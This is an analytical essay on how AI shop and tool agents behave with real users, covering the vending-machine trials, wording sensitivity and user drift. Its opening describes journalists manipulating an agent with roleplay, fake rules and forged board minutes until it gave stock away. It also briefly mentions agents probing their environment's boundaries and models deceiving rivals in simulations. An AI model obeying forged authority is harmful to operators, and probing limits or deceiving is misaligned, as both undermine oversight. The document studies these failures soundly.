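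The first version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a handful of people were in the Slack channel. Then Stern's team let in nearly 70 journalists. The investigations reporter Katherine Long used more than 140 messages to persuade the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Another journalist cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero.

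By then the agent had also approved orders for a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, given them all away, and lost more than $1,000. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 spending limit, so either a person approved that order or the limit failed.

After a week, Anthropic switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the supervising agent. For a while it rejected price cuts and special orders. Long then produced a document describing the business as a company whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff, along with forged board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the supervisor's power to approve decisions and stopped all for-profit sales. The shop agent passed this on to the supervisor, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again.

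A larger crowd would have made a collapse more likely even if each newcomer had been no craftier than the first few users. If each person independently has a 2% chance of talking the agent into free stock, the chance that at least one of n people succeeds is 1 − 0.98^n, which is about 10% for five people and 76% for 70. The true chance probably rose faster than this formula suggests, because the journalists shared a channel and could build on each other's attempts. A successful trick also sets the price for everyone, whereas a customer who tricks a refund agent usually gets one refund.

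### Four explanations

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told PYMNTS that the biggest difference between the simulation and the office was that human customers could interact with the agent in the office. The best evidence for this is the comparison between the office and the newsroom. Anthropic says it brought the set-ups of both phases to the Journal. With Sonnet 4.5 and a supervisor, the office business mostly made money, while a similar arrangement in the newsroom gave its stock away within about two weeks.

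Petersson also said that the office machine was running so well after six months that it had become a little boring (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). That would have been around the time of the newsroom trial. Petersson has an interest in the machine's success, but Anthropic's figures also suggest that it was running well.

The office customers were not typical of the public either. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven real machines, all at AI companies or firms close to the field. These customers knew more about language models than most shoppers do, and Anthropic's staff had played with their machine for months. The journalists had a few weeks with theirs and good reason to look for an entertaining failure.

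Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Stern another explanation, that the agent's context window (the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once) may have filled up. As conversations pile up, the model can lose track of its goals and rules. The timing fits, since both versions behaved well at first. But more people also arrived in the first week, and every extra message was another attempt at persuasion as well as more text in the context window.

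The second collapse fits this explanation less well. The shop agent had not forgotten its supervisor, because it passed the forged decision on to the supervisor, which treated it as genuine. A direct test would be to show the same minutes to a newly started copy of the agent. If that copy also gave in, a full context window would not be necessary for the collapse.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the trial, told Stern that the model also had fewer guardrails than the Claude models offered to the public. This may help explain why the newsroom agent offered to buy stun guns and cigarettes. It explains the free snacks less well, because such guardrails mainly block dangerous requests, and a model that reliably refused to buy weapons could still believe a forged board decision about prices.

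Anthropic mainly suspects that the cause is training the models to be helpful, and thinks the agent made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. This would explain the phase-one discounts, which customers often got just by asking, and the supervisor's approval of most of the lenient requests it received. The simulated price-fixing makes it harder to treat softness as a fixed trait, since newer Anthropic models have deceived and undercut others. The models may be accommodating towards someone who seems to be their user and tough on a rival or supplier, but the models, the prompts and the people they dealt with all differed between these cases.

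| Setting | Model | Who could write to the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, first version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Simulated parties | $2,217.93, against $844.05 for a person |
| Office, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic staff | Lost money |
| Office, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Anthropic staff in three cities | Loss-making weeks largely gone |
| Newsroom, first version | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A handful of journalists, then nearly 70 | More than $1,000 down |
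| Newsroom, second version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Journalists | Everything free again |

No two rows differ only in the users. Between the simulation and the office, the model changed along with the customers. Between the office phases, Anthropic changed the model, prompts, tools and supervision while the staff grew bored. Even the arrival of the 70 journalists in the first week brought more people, more text and more determined attempts to trick the agent, all at once. The evidence supports the claim that a shop agent can do well with one group and fail badly with another, but it does not show how much of the failure comes from each cause. Anthropic could narrow down the causes by sending the newsroom's messages to several versions of the agent that differ in one feature at a time.

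### Shops open to the street

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco, where the agent serves whoever walks in. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent, nicknamed Luna, $100,000 and a credit card. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a smaller Google model for speech. Customers pick up a corded phone to tell it what they are buying, and two human employees greet them and restock the shelves.

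The agent has responded inconsistently to people who ask for favours. One customer offered to make a YouTube video about the shop in return for a discount and got a free sweatshirt. An NBC News reporter tried the same approach for a candle, and the agent declined, according to PYMNTS. With one attempt each, the difference could be due to the wording, the product or chance. A free sweatshirt for publicity may be a sensible trade if the customer makes the video.

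The agent did better in a second newsroom test than in the first. In mid-2026, Andon Labs had an agent buy conference supplies for about 25 Fortune editors and reporters. Lichtenberg writes that they immediately tried to break it. One editor sent a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told the agent to treat a request as officially approved, but the agent refused.

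This does not show that newer agents can detect forgeries. Petersson's relief that illegal goods were hard to get suggests that the letter was a request for something the agent would have refused anyway, whereas the Wall Street Journal's forgeries were meant to get free snacks. Ordinary work caused more trouble. When dozens of requests came in at once, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

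Rules an agent writes for itself help only while it remembers them. In August 2026, the Andon Market agent dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after it was reminded of the staff policy it had written and forgotten (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

At a Stockholm café that Andon Labs opened in the same month as the shop, an agent based on Google's Gemini ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, along with canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) quotes an Andon Labs employee who blames the context window. Once an order drops out of the window, the agent no longer has a record of placing it. This explanation fits the café better than the newsroom, because nobody at the café was trying to persuade the agent to buy gloves.

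Both businesses have lost money, mostly for ordinary commercial reasons. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reports that Andon Market had lost about $13,000 by late April and needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, by the agent's own estimate. Rent alone is about $250 a day. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeats a local reporter's finding in September that the shop had no customers. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reported in November that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the model often costs as much as the café takes in that day, or more.

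The café's agent seems to have driven some of its customers away. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that over the summer the agent saw pastries going to waste and stopped ordering any fresh food, leaving a packaged chocolate ball as the only thing to eat. A barista described office workers and families coming in at lunchtime, asking for food and leaving. Sales records do not include customers who leave without buying, so an agent relying on those records would see less waste but not the missed lunch sales.

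## How rewording the same request changes what an agent does

The Andon Market agent gave one customer a free sweatshirt and turned down a reporter's similar request. Testing whether the wording made the difference would require sending the agent several versions of the same request, each many times. Researchers now run tests like this on rewording, which changes a request's phrasing but not its meaning. A stock exchange doesn't need these tests because an order to sell 100 shares at $50 can take only one form.

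### Why one meaning can lead to two actions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats. "Please refund my kettle" and "kettle leaks, want my money back" are different sequences, so they give different probabilities. Training brings the probabilities for similar sentences close together but doesn't guarantee that they match. A small difference can change which function the agent calls when the refund and exchange functions are almost equally likely, but not when the refund function is far more likely than every alternative.

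Wording also carries cues about the writer. In the text a model learns from, someone who quotes the terms of sale usually gets a more careful reply than someone who types in fragments, and the model can reproduce that pattern. Some differences in wording change the request itself. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models identical genetic data with two prompts of similar meaning but slightly different emphasis, and the models selected different genes. Part of that difference may have come from the models following the change in emphasis.

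An early difference in what an agent does affects every later step. If the agent calls the exchange function for the leaking kettle, the result is added to the text the model reads next. The agent then confirms a replacement, and the customer has to undo an order before getting any money back. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that most research on phrasing has used single questions, where a misreading cannot affect later steps. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in bug reports from software for building agents. In one report, a user's typo ended up in the name of a tool that did not exist and crashed the program. In another, a paraphrased request went to the wrong tool.

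Rules enforced by software can depend on wording too. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), an agent had to carry out the steps of a project when asked, and a software gate blocked any step that was premature or already done. The agent scored about 0.3 without the gate and 0.98 with it. When another model reworded the requests, the score without the gate held steady but the score with it fell. The program that matched requests to steps had mistaken "the major equipment acquisition" for a neighbouring step. A price floor doesn't have this weakness because it compares two numbers.

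### Measuring sensitivity to wording

Suppose customers phrase one refund request in ten equally common ways (the figures are invented). The agent handles eight of them correctly 95% of the time and the other two 40% of the time, so its mean success rate is 84% and its worst-case rate across wordings is 40%. A developer who tests only one wording, chosen at random, has an 80% chance of reporting 95% and a 20% chance of reporting 40%.

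The measure pass^k, which τ-bench made popular, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time with the wordings 80% of customers use, and 40% of the time with the wordings the other 20% use, has a mean success rate of 84%. Customers tend to stick to their own way of writing, so the chance of three successes in a row is 0.95³, about 86%, for the first group and 0.4³, about 6%, for the second. The average over all customers is 0.8 × 86% + 0.2 × 6%, or about 70%. Cubing the mean gives only 59%, because it assumes that every attempt carries the same risk. The actual failures fall repeatedly on the same people, and the 20% of customers with the less successful wordings experience three quarters of them.

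Real results show the same clustering by question. *EarthRecord* (2026) put 226 questions about satellite images to each model three times. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, was right on 40% of attempts. If its chance of success had been the same on every question, it would have been right all three times on less than 7% of them, but it was on 19%. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 89% of attempts and all three times on 85% of questions, compared with the 70% expected if its chance of success had been the same on every question.

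The variance of the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) splits into two parts. If p_w is the success rate with wording w and p̄ is the mean, then:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_w(1 − p_w) + average of (p_w − p̄)²

The first average is the variance within one wording, which is the noise that remains when the same message is sent repeatedly. The other is the variance between wordings. In the example, 0.134 = 0.086 + 0.048, so wording accounts for about 36% of the variance. Repeating one test message measures only the noise, which can be misleading. In the gene experiment in *When Stability Fails*, each prompt gave highly stable results when repeated, but the results differed between prompts.

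The split also determines whether it helps to try again in different words:

| Three attempts at the refund | All three succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Customer repeats the same wording | 70% | 96% |
| Customer uses a random wording each time | 59% | 99.6% |

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave four models about 400 questions in seven wordings and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, two answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen3-8B on one set, the rates were 17.2% and 6.6%. Spreading five attempts over five wordings, rather than repeating one, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance that all five succeeded by 0.5 to 11.3 points. A customer who gets a wrong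 answer is therefore more likely to get a right one by rephrasing the question than by repeating it, and an operator who needs every answer to be right should test with several phrasings.

These averages depend on how often people use each wording, just as an operational profile depends on how often people make each kind of request. Xingyu Zhao (2026) therefore argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a reliability claim should specify the users and conditions it covers. Faghih and colleagues weight all wordings equally because they had no record of how often people use each one.

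### Paraphrase and formatting

The main experiment by Faghih and colleagues tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks, including BFCL, in which the model must produce a correct tool call. One model paraphrased the requests, and other models checked that the meaning was unchanged. Human reviewers agreed with those checks on 97% to 98% of pairs. On 20% to 24% of BFCL tasks, the typical model succeeded with some wordings and failed with others.

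Two models with nearly the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they handle rewordings of a request. On BFCL, GPT-5.4 mini scored 9.6 points higher than the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B when a task counted as solved only if all five wordings succeeded, but 6.8 points lower when one success was enough. GPT-5.4 mini is the better choice for refunds, where a wrong payment is hard to reverse. The smaller model might suit a job where software can check each result and try again.

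Zhou and colleagues found much smaller effects from rewording. They tested 21 models, most of them small, on 199 tool-calling tasks and on altered copies of those tasks. Typos and paraphrases in the request or the tool descriptions lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for every model. Misleading information about the tools lowered it by about 40 points, and errors while a tool was running lowered it by about 30. With 199 tasks, the margin of error on each model's drop is about 7 points, so many of the small effects could be zero.

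Both results can be true because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If a rewording turned 12% of tasks from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right, the average would fall by only 2 percentage points, even though the outcome would have changed on 22% of tasks.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents running 15 models on longer tasks, with 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Prompt robustness, measured as accuracy on these versions divided by accuracy on the original and capped at 1, varied substantially from model to model. Tool failures and format changes, such as different date styles or renamed database fields, made little difference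 to most models. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a failing tool seems harder to handle than a casually worded request.

Their measure depends on which wording counts as the original. In the refund example, it is just under 0.9 if the original is a good wording. If the original is one of the two bad wordings, the rewordings do better than the original, and the measure caps the result at a perfect 1. Real customers would meet the same agent in both cases. Such cases partly offset each other over many tasks, but 26 tasks is a small number.

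Operators also word their instructions differently, and this may affect rare behaviour more than common behaviour. *Read and Ignore* (2026) left agents to work with few or no instructions and repeated the test with reworded prompts, across 80 runs and two models. The agents still spent most of their time exploring and used up all their turns. But one model's rate of boundary probing, in which an agent tests the limits of its environment, fell from about three turns per run to almost none. An operator who tried only the reworded prompt would have concluded that the model hardly ever probed boundaries.

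### Spelling and dialect

Spelling mistakes change the tokens more than a synonym does, because a misspelt word often breaks into unfamiliar pieces. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) added realistic errors to translation instructions for six models. Misspellings hurt the results most, and simplified phrasing occasionally improved them. When results got worse, the model had usually not translated the text or had added other tasks, such as trying to correct it. The choice of original prompt affected the results more than most of the errors did. This gives the shop an advantage over a customer who writes one message, because the shop can try many versions of its instructions.

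A model's robustness to typos is weak evidence of its robustness to other non-standard writing. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) compared typos with imitated second-language English on open-ended tasks. ChatGPT's performance dropped a lot when prompts imitated second-language English and seemed less sensitive to typos, whereas heavy typos did more harm to Qwen. On a multiple-choice test, the losses were small. An agent reading a complaint has no list of options to choose from, so the open-ended results are probably a better guide to how it will perform.

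*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) rewrote multiple-choice questions with the grammar of several varieties of English, so that "She is always studying" became "She always be studying". Three models did worse on the non-standard versions in nearly all cases, although the correct answers were the same. These tests only involved answering questions, but researchers have also found dialect gaps on τ-bench, where the model acts through tools. The rewriting software was designed to make rare dialect features more common, so the gap for real speakers could be smaller.

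One proposed cause is that models cannot tell which dialect they are reading. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that even Claude Opus 4.1 had trouble identifying varieties such as Nigerian, Canadian and Philippine English, and concluded that a model that cannot identify the dialect cannot reliably understand the request. That conclusion seems too strong, because people can understand a speaker without being able to place the accent.

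Dialect matters more than its average effect suggests because people use the same dialect from one message to the next. A customer whose grammar lowers the agent's success rate gets the lower rate on every request, whereas a typo may cause only one request to fail.

### Missing details

Many real requests leave out something that the test version includes. For example, a customer with two kettles on the account writes "refund the kettle". If the agent picks one, it will be wrong about half the time, and asking would take only one message. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the responses of research agents into three groups: those that ask, those that state an assumption and carry on, and those that show no sign of noticing the gap. Stating an assumption works well in a research report because the reader can correct it, but with a refund, the money may already have gone to the wrong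 card by the time the customer reads the assumption.

Vague instructions also account for some of the variation between runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) rewrote task descriptions to spell out what counted as success. Agents based on GPT-5, Claude and Kimi then succeeded more often, both on a single run and on all three runs in a row, though Kimi's gain in reliability was smaller. With the original descriptions, an agent could follow a different reasonable interpretation each time, and only some of those interpretations passed the test. Some failures that look like noise in the model may therefore come from the wording of the request.

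Agents that ask more questions do not necessarily do better. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares each fully specified task with six versions in which information is ambiguous or missing. The potential gain from clarification is the share of runs in which the agent asks, multiplied by how much complete information would have helped in those runs. If an agent asks in 30% of runs and complete information would raise its success rate in those runs by 40 points, the answers can add at most 12 points overall. Questions about requests that were already clear add nothing and may drive customers away.

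The way a test prompts an agent to ask questions can affect the result. *LHAW* (2026) gives agents a tool for asking the user and tells them that the task may lack critical information. The agent still has to work out whether anything is missing, but customers do not usually give this warning.

### Requests spread over several messages

People often give details bit by bit. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 414 tasks that eight models received either in one message or in pieces over several turns. Mean accuracy was 91.7% with one message and 55.4% with several, although the information was the same. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 95% to 51% on the tool-calling tasks, but only from 97% to 88% on the programming tasks.

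The experiment then added ordinary conversational exchanges. Two clarifying questions that changed nothing lowered mean accuracy from 55.4% to 51.0%. When the user proposed a change and then rejected it, accuracy was 47.4%. In one example, a shopper who wants four bags considers buying two and decides against it, so the total should stay at $300, but a model that acts on the dropped idea answers $150. Chen and colleagues found that the new errors often contained rejected or outdated details, as if the models treated everything mentioned as still current. A shop's agent could make the same kind of error by giving store credit to a customer who asked about it but decided to stay with the credit card.

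In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), GPT-5.2's score similarly fell from 92.7% to 48.5% when its instructions arrived in pieces. This result and the previous one build on *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), which acknowledges that a user who reveals one fact per message can seem unrealistic. To check how much this mattered, the paper split 31 instructions into two to eight parts and found a large rise in unreliability with only two.

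According to *SeDT* (2026), the original experiment found a 16% fall in aptitude, the score a model reaches on its better attempts, and a 112% increase in unreliability, the gap between its better and worse attempts. The increase in unreliability matters more than the fall in aptitude. The models could usually still do the task, but they succeeded less often.

One remedy is to restate the whole request before acting. The retailer's policy in τ-bench requires the agent to list the details and wait for a yes, which gives the customer a chance to catch a leftover detail. Another is training. Chen and colleagues trained four models to give the same answers at the end of a long conversation as they gave when the complete request came in one message. Mean accuracy rose by 10.8 points, well short of the 36-point drop. *Found in Conversation* (2026), however, describes the gap from missing information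 as largely closeable, using a model's own single-message answers as the guide.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

Most of these tests use tasks that are hard for at least some models, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a group, they averaged 86%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%.

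The exam tests more than rewording, because its variants may change the objects or the layout as well as the words, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so a shop agent that reads only text would probably avoid most of them, but one that judges photographs of broken kettles would not. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one model in a small panel had got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than an ordinary mix of easy questions would produce. The questions also involve no tools. Even so, when a model scores 97% on simple questions and 86% on consistency, an operator has reason to ask for both numbers.

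### Are newer models less sensitive?

Several results suggest that recent models are fairly robust to rewording. Rabanser and colleagues, who tested models up to mid-2026, found modest improvements in prompt robustness among the latest ones. In *ManagerBench* (2025), a test of whether models in managerial roles avoid harmful choices, paraphrasing the goals moved the harm-avoidance scores of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 by less than 0.2 points, though Gemini's moved by 5. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people give the same answer to paraphrased survey questions about values around 85% of the time, while eight of nine models did so 100% of the time. However, answering an opinion survey is much simpler than handling a refund conversation.

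Stronger models also give steadier results when they repeat a task. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had agents diagnose the causes of software failures three times each. When the agents used OpenAI's larger Sol model instead of the smaller Luna, the share of cases they solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share they solved on some runs and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. The wording was the same in every run, so these results don't show how much the models would differ if it changed.

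Release date alone is a poor guide to how well a model handles rewording. In the satellite-image test, GPT-6 Luna gave mixed results on 100 of 226 questions, compared with 36 for the older Gemini 3 Flash and 13 for Claude Opus 5.5. Small, cheap models appeal to a shop that answers thousands of messages, but they may need the most testing.

Turning on a model's reasoning can make its answers more or less consistent across rewordings. Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. On school mathematics problems, reasoning raised the share solved in every wording by more than it raised accuracy. On a general-knowledge test, it lowered accuracy by an average of 3 points and the share of questions answered correctly in every wording by 10.9 points. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on that test rose by 6.2 points, but the share it answered correctly in every wording fell by 4.4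 points, so an operator who compared only accuracy would have counted the change as an improvement.

Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 95% to 51% on tool calls, which is the strongest evidence against assuming that the problem will disappear as models improve. It lost only 9 points on programming when the request arrived in pieces. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress on conversational coding may explain why some models hold up better on programming. If so, robustness comes from training on a particular kind of work and does not automatically carry over to other work, such as handling refunds.

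An operator can check how sensitive a new model is to rewording with little extra testing. Faghih and colleagues found that testing half the tasks in two wordings each, which takes as many runs as testing every task once, estimated mean success about as precisely as the usual accuracy score on all but their smallest benchmark. The shop could give the agent 500 of its 1,000 test requests in two phrasings each, preferably taken from real customers, and count how often the outcome changes.

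## How the mix of users and requests changes over time

Rewording a request doesn't change its meaning, but what customers ask an agent to do also changes over several months, as new customers arrive with different needs and existing ones change their habits. Traders join and leave a stock exchange too, but new traders can only send the same few types of order.

The overall failure rate depends on the mix of requests, so it can rise when new users bring harder ones, even if the agent handles each kind as well as before. Finding out whether this happens with real users requires dated records of conversations over a long period, with some way to tell users apart.

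### A public record of a million conversations

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a record of conversations with two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4. The researchers put the chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and users agreed to let their conversations be published in return for free access. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the chatbots collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. Each conversation has a time, a rough location and a scrambled version of the address, which researchers can use as a stand-in for the user.

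These users were not typical of the public. Zhao and colleagues think most were connected with the IT community, and links on Reddit drew in members of particular forums. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with conversations on Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot for the general public. Among the least active users, programming accounted for 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% on Copilot, while shopping accounted for 0.6% and 1.7%. WildChat is therefore a poor guide to what a shop's customers will ask, but it can show how requests change as a user base changes.

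### The LENS experiment

Seegmiller and Preum used WildChat to test how well a model tuned on one set of users serves another. Their method, called LENS, starts from 479,000 first messages in English and the chatbots' replies to them. They split these in three ways:

- By time, into 12 equal blocks in date order, which they call months. A model learned from prompts up to one month and answered prompts from a later one (64 pairings).
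- By user group, into eight groups defined by when a user first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day (56 pairings).
- By place, into nine locations including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo (72 pairings).

The 192 pairings draw on 27 different training sets. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three open-weight models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on each set, giving 81 models. In each pairing, they compared the fine-tuned model with an "oracle", the same base model tuned on prompts from the same population as the test prompts, but not on the test prompts themselves. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie. For a shop, this is like comparing an agent tuned on last year's customer messages with one tuned on this year's, with both answering this year's messages.

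### How MAUVE compares two sets of prompts

To measure how far the training and test prompts differed, Seegmiller and Preum used MAUVE. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed it to compare machine-written text with human text. A language model first turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. A clustering program sorts the texts from both collections into groups, and the share of each collection in each group gives two histograms, P and Q. MAUVE blends them in every proportion, R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and uses KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, to compare P and Q with each blend. Each λ gives one point on a curve:

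(exp(−c × KL(Q|R_λ)), exp(−c × KL(P|R_λ)))

The score is the area under the curve, which is 1 for identical distributions and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

The researcher chooses a constant c that sets how fast the score falls as two collections diverge. A score of 0.54 therefore does not mean that 54% of the prompts match. For two collections with no group in common, the formula gives 0.5 if c is 1 and about 0.004 if c is 5. A score is informative only when compared with a baseline calculated in the same way, which is why Seegmiller and Preum also scored random splits of WildChat.

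| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.96 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as a "73% average loss". This is the average of the three loss rates, each the share of head-to-head comparisons that the oracle won. It does not mean that quality fell by 73%, because GPT-4o recorded which answer was better but not by how much. A model whose answers were always slightly worse would lose every comparison, though its users might never notice.

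The model with older training data lost 44% of comparisons, close to the 42% that two equally good models would each lose if they tied 16% of the time. Leaving out ties, it lost about 54%. Its disadvantage grew with the gap in time. In one pairing, a model tuned on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of comparisons on prompts from month 7 and won 30%. With a mismatch in user group or place instead of time, the mismatched model lost about 98% or 99% of the comparisons that had a winner.

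### Why the losses between groups may be too high

Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the loss rate between groups was twice as high. This is partly because the oracle in the time test was trained on every month up to the test month, including the months the older model was trained on. If the older model's training stopped at month 5 and the test used month 6, about six sevenths of the oracle's training prompts came from the same months as the older model's. In the tests between groups or places, the two models' training data had no such overlap.

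Templated prompts may also have helped the oracle. Some heavy users repeatedly sent the same long instruction with only one part changed. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates but not near-duplicates, so an oracle could have trained on almost the same prompt it was later tested on and learned the format of the reply. Shoppers rarely send templated prompts, although a business customer's ordering software might.

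A loss rate for random splits would have shown how often a model loses to one tuned on a different sample of the same users. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the 87% comes from differences between users and how much from the procedure.

The replies the models learned to imitate also changed over time. According to Zhao and colleagues, the GPT-4 chatbot was offline from July to October 2023 because of its cost, and from January 2024 it handled more conversations than the GPT-3.5 chatbot. An oracle tuned on later months therefore often imitated a stronger model, so it might have won some comparisons even if users' prompts had not changed.

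The larger Qwen model did no better than the smaller one. It lost 45% of comparisons over time and 89% between groups, while the smaller model lost 44% and 88%. Both models are small by current standards, and the experiment covers only first messages from 2023 and 2024, with text replies and no tool calls. GPT-4o was the only judge. The results apply most directly to a shop that tunes a small model on its own customer logs. A shop that rents a large general-purpose model avoids that narrow training, but its test requests still become outdated, and OpenAI has measured how much older prompts distort forecasts of a model's failures.

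### What changed in the prompts

Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of prompts, 30 for each kind of split. Later prompts tended to be longer and more specific, often with rules about format. A typical prompt from month 4 asked for sentences containing the word "impartial", while one from month 9 set out guidelines for writing instructions to an image generator. Heavy users relied on templates, and light users asked about a wider range of things. Prompts from different places differed in their cultural references and in how much another language influenced their English. One prompt from Paris was in French, despite the filter for English.

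Each pair matched a prompt highly typical of the training set with one highly atypical of it, so the pairs exaggerate the average change. Šekrst and Karlić found a trend in the opposite direction, with prompts from 2025 more fragmentary and less polite than those from 2023. The two studies took conversations from different sources and periods, so both trends may be real. An operator who updated an old test set by making every request longer could easily make it less like what customers now write.

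### New users or new habits

Average behavior on a service can change because individual users change or because different people arrive. To separate the two, Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 Copilot users between April and September 2024 and compared them with a daily sample of all conversations. Across the whole service, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of tasks, and requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. Individual users' messages became 6% to 10% more complex, as measured by sentence length, while the changes across the whole service were about three times as large.

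Most of the change in Copilot use came from new users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that, among people who used Copilot on four days or fewer, those who joined later behaved differently from those who joined earlier. Heavy users already differed from light users in their first conversations, and the gap between the two groups was about ten times as large as the change in a typical user over time.

New and experienced users of AI agents behave differently, but the difference may not come from learning. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as growing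 trust combined with active monitoring. But people who reach 750 sessions may have been unusual from the start, as Copilot's heavy users were.

The same doubt applies to Anthropic's *Economic Index report* of March 2026, which covers its chatbot. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, and about 3 points more often when comparing the same kind of task. Anthropic notes that people who gave up on the chatbot are missing from the data, which would make long-standing users look better.

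A shop could tell whether new or returning customers are driving a change in requests by comparing this month's newcomers with last month's, and returning customers with their own earlier requests. If newcomers are driving the change, the shop needs test requests from them. If returning customers' requests have changed, even those collected from the same people a year ago are out of date.

The agent can also change what people ask for. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) studied 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. The share of conversations in which users followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, with a marked increase after the release of GPT-4o. This is a reason for a shop to test its agent on the follow-up requests the agent invites. For example, if the agent starts ending its replies with an offer to look for a replacement, more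 customers will ask for replacements.

### How the use of agents has changed since 2025

The work people give to agents has changed quickly. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while writing documents and analysing data together rose from about 10% to 20%. Operating software, which includes installing and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. By April, a test set built from typical October sessions would have contained too much bug fixing and too little data analysis.

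Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found similar changes in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest outside software development. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that about 20% of Codex's more than 5 million weekly users were knowledge workers who are not developers. These figures come from companies that sell the agents, and models classified the tasks by reading transcripts, so the direction of change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

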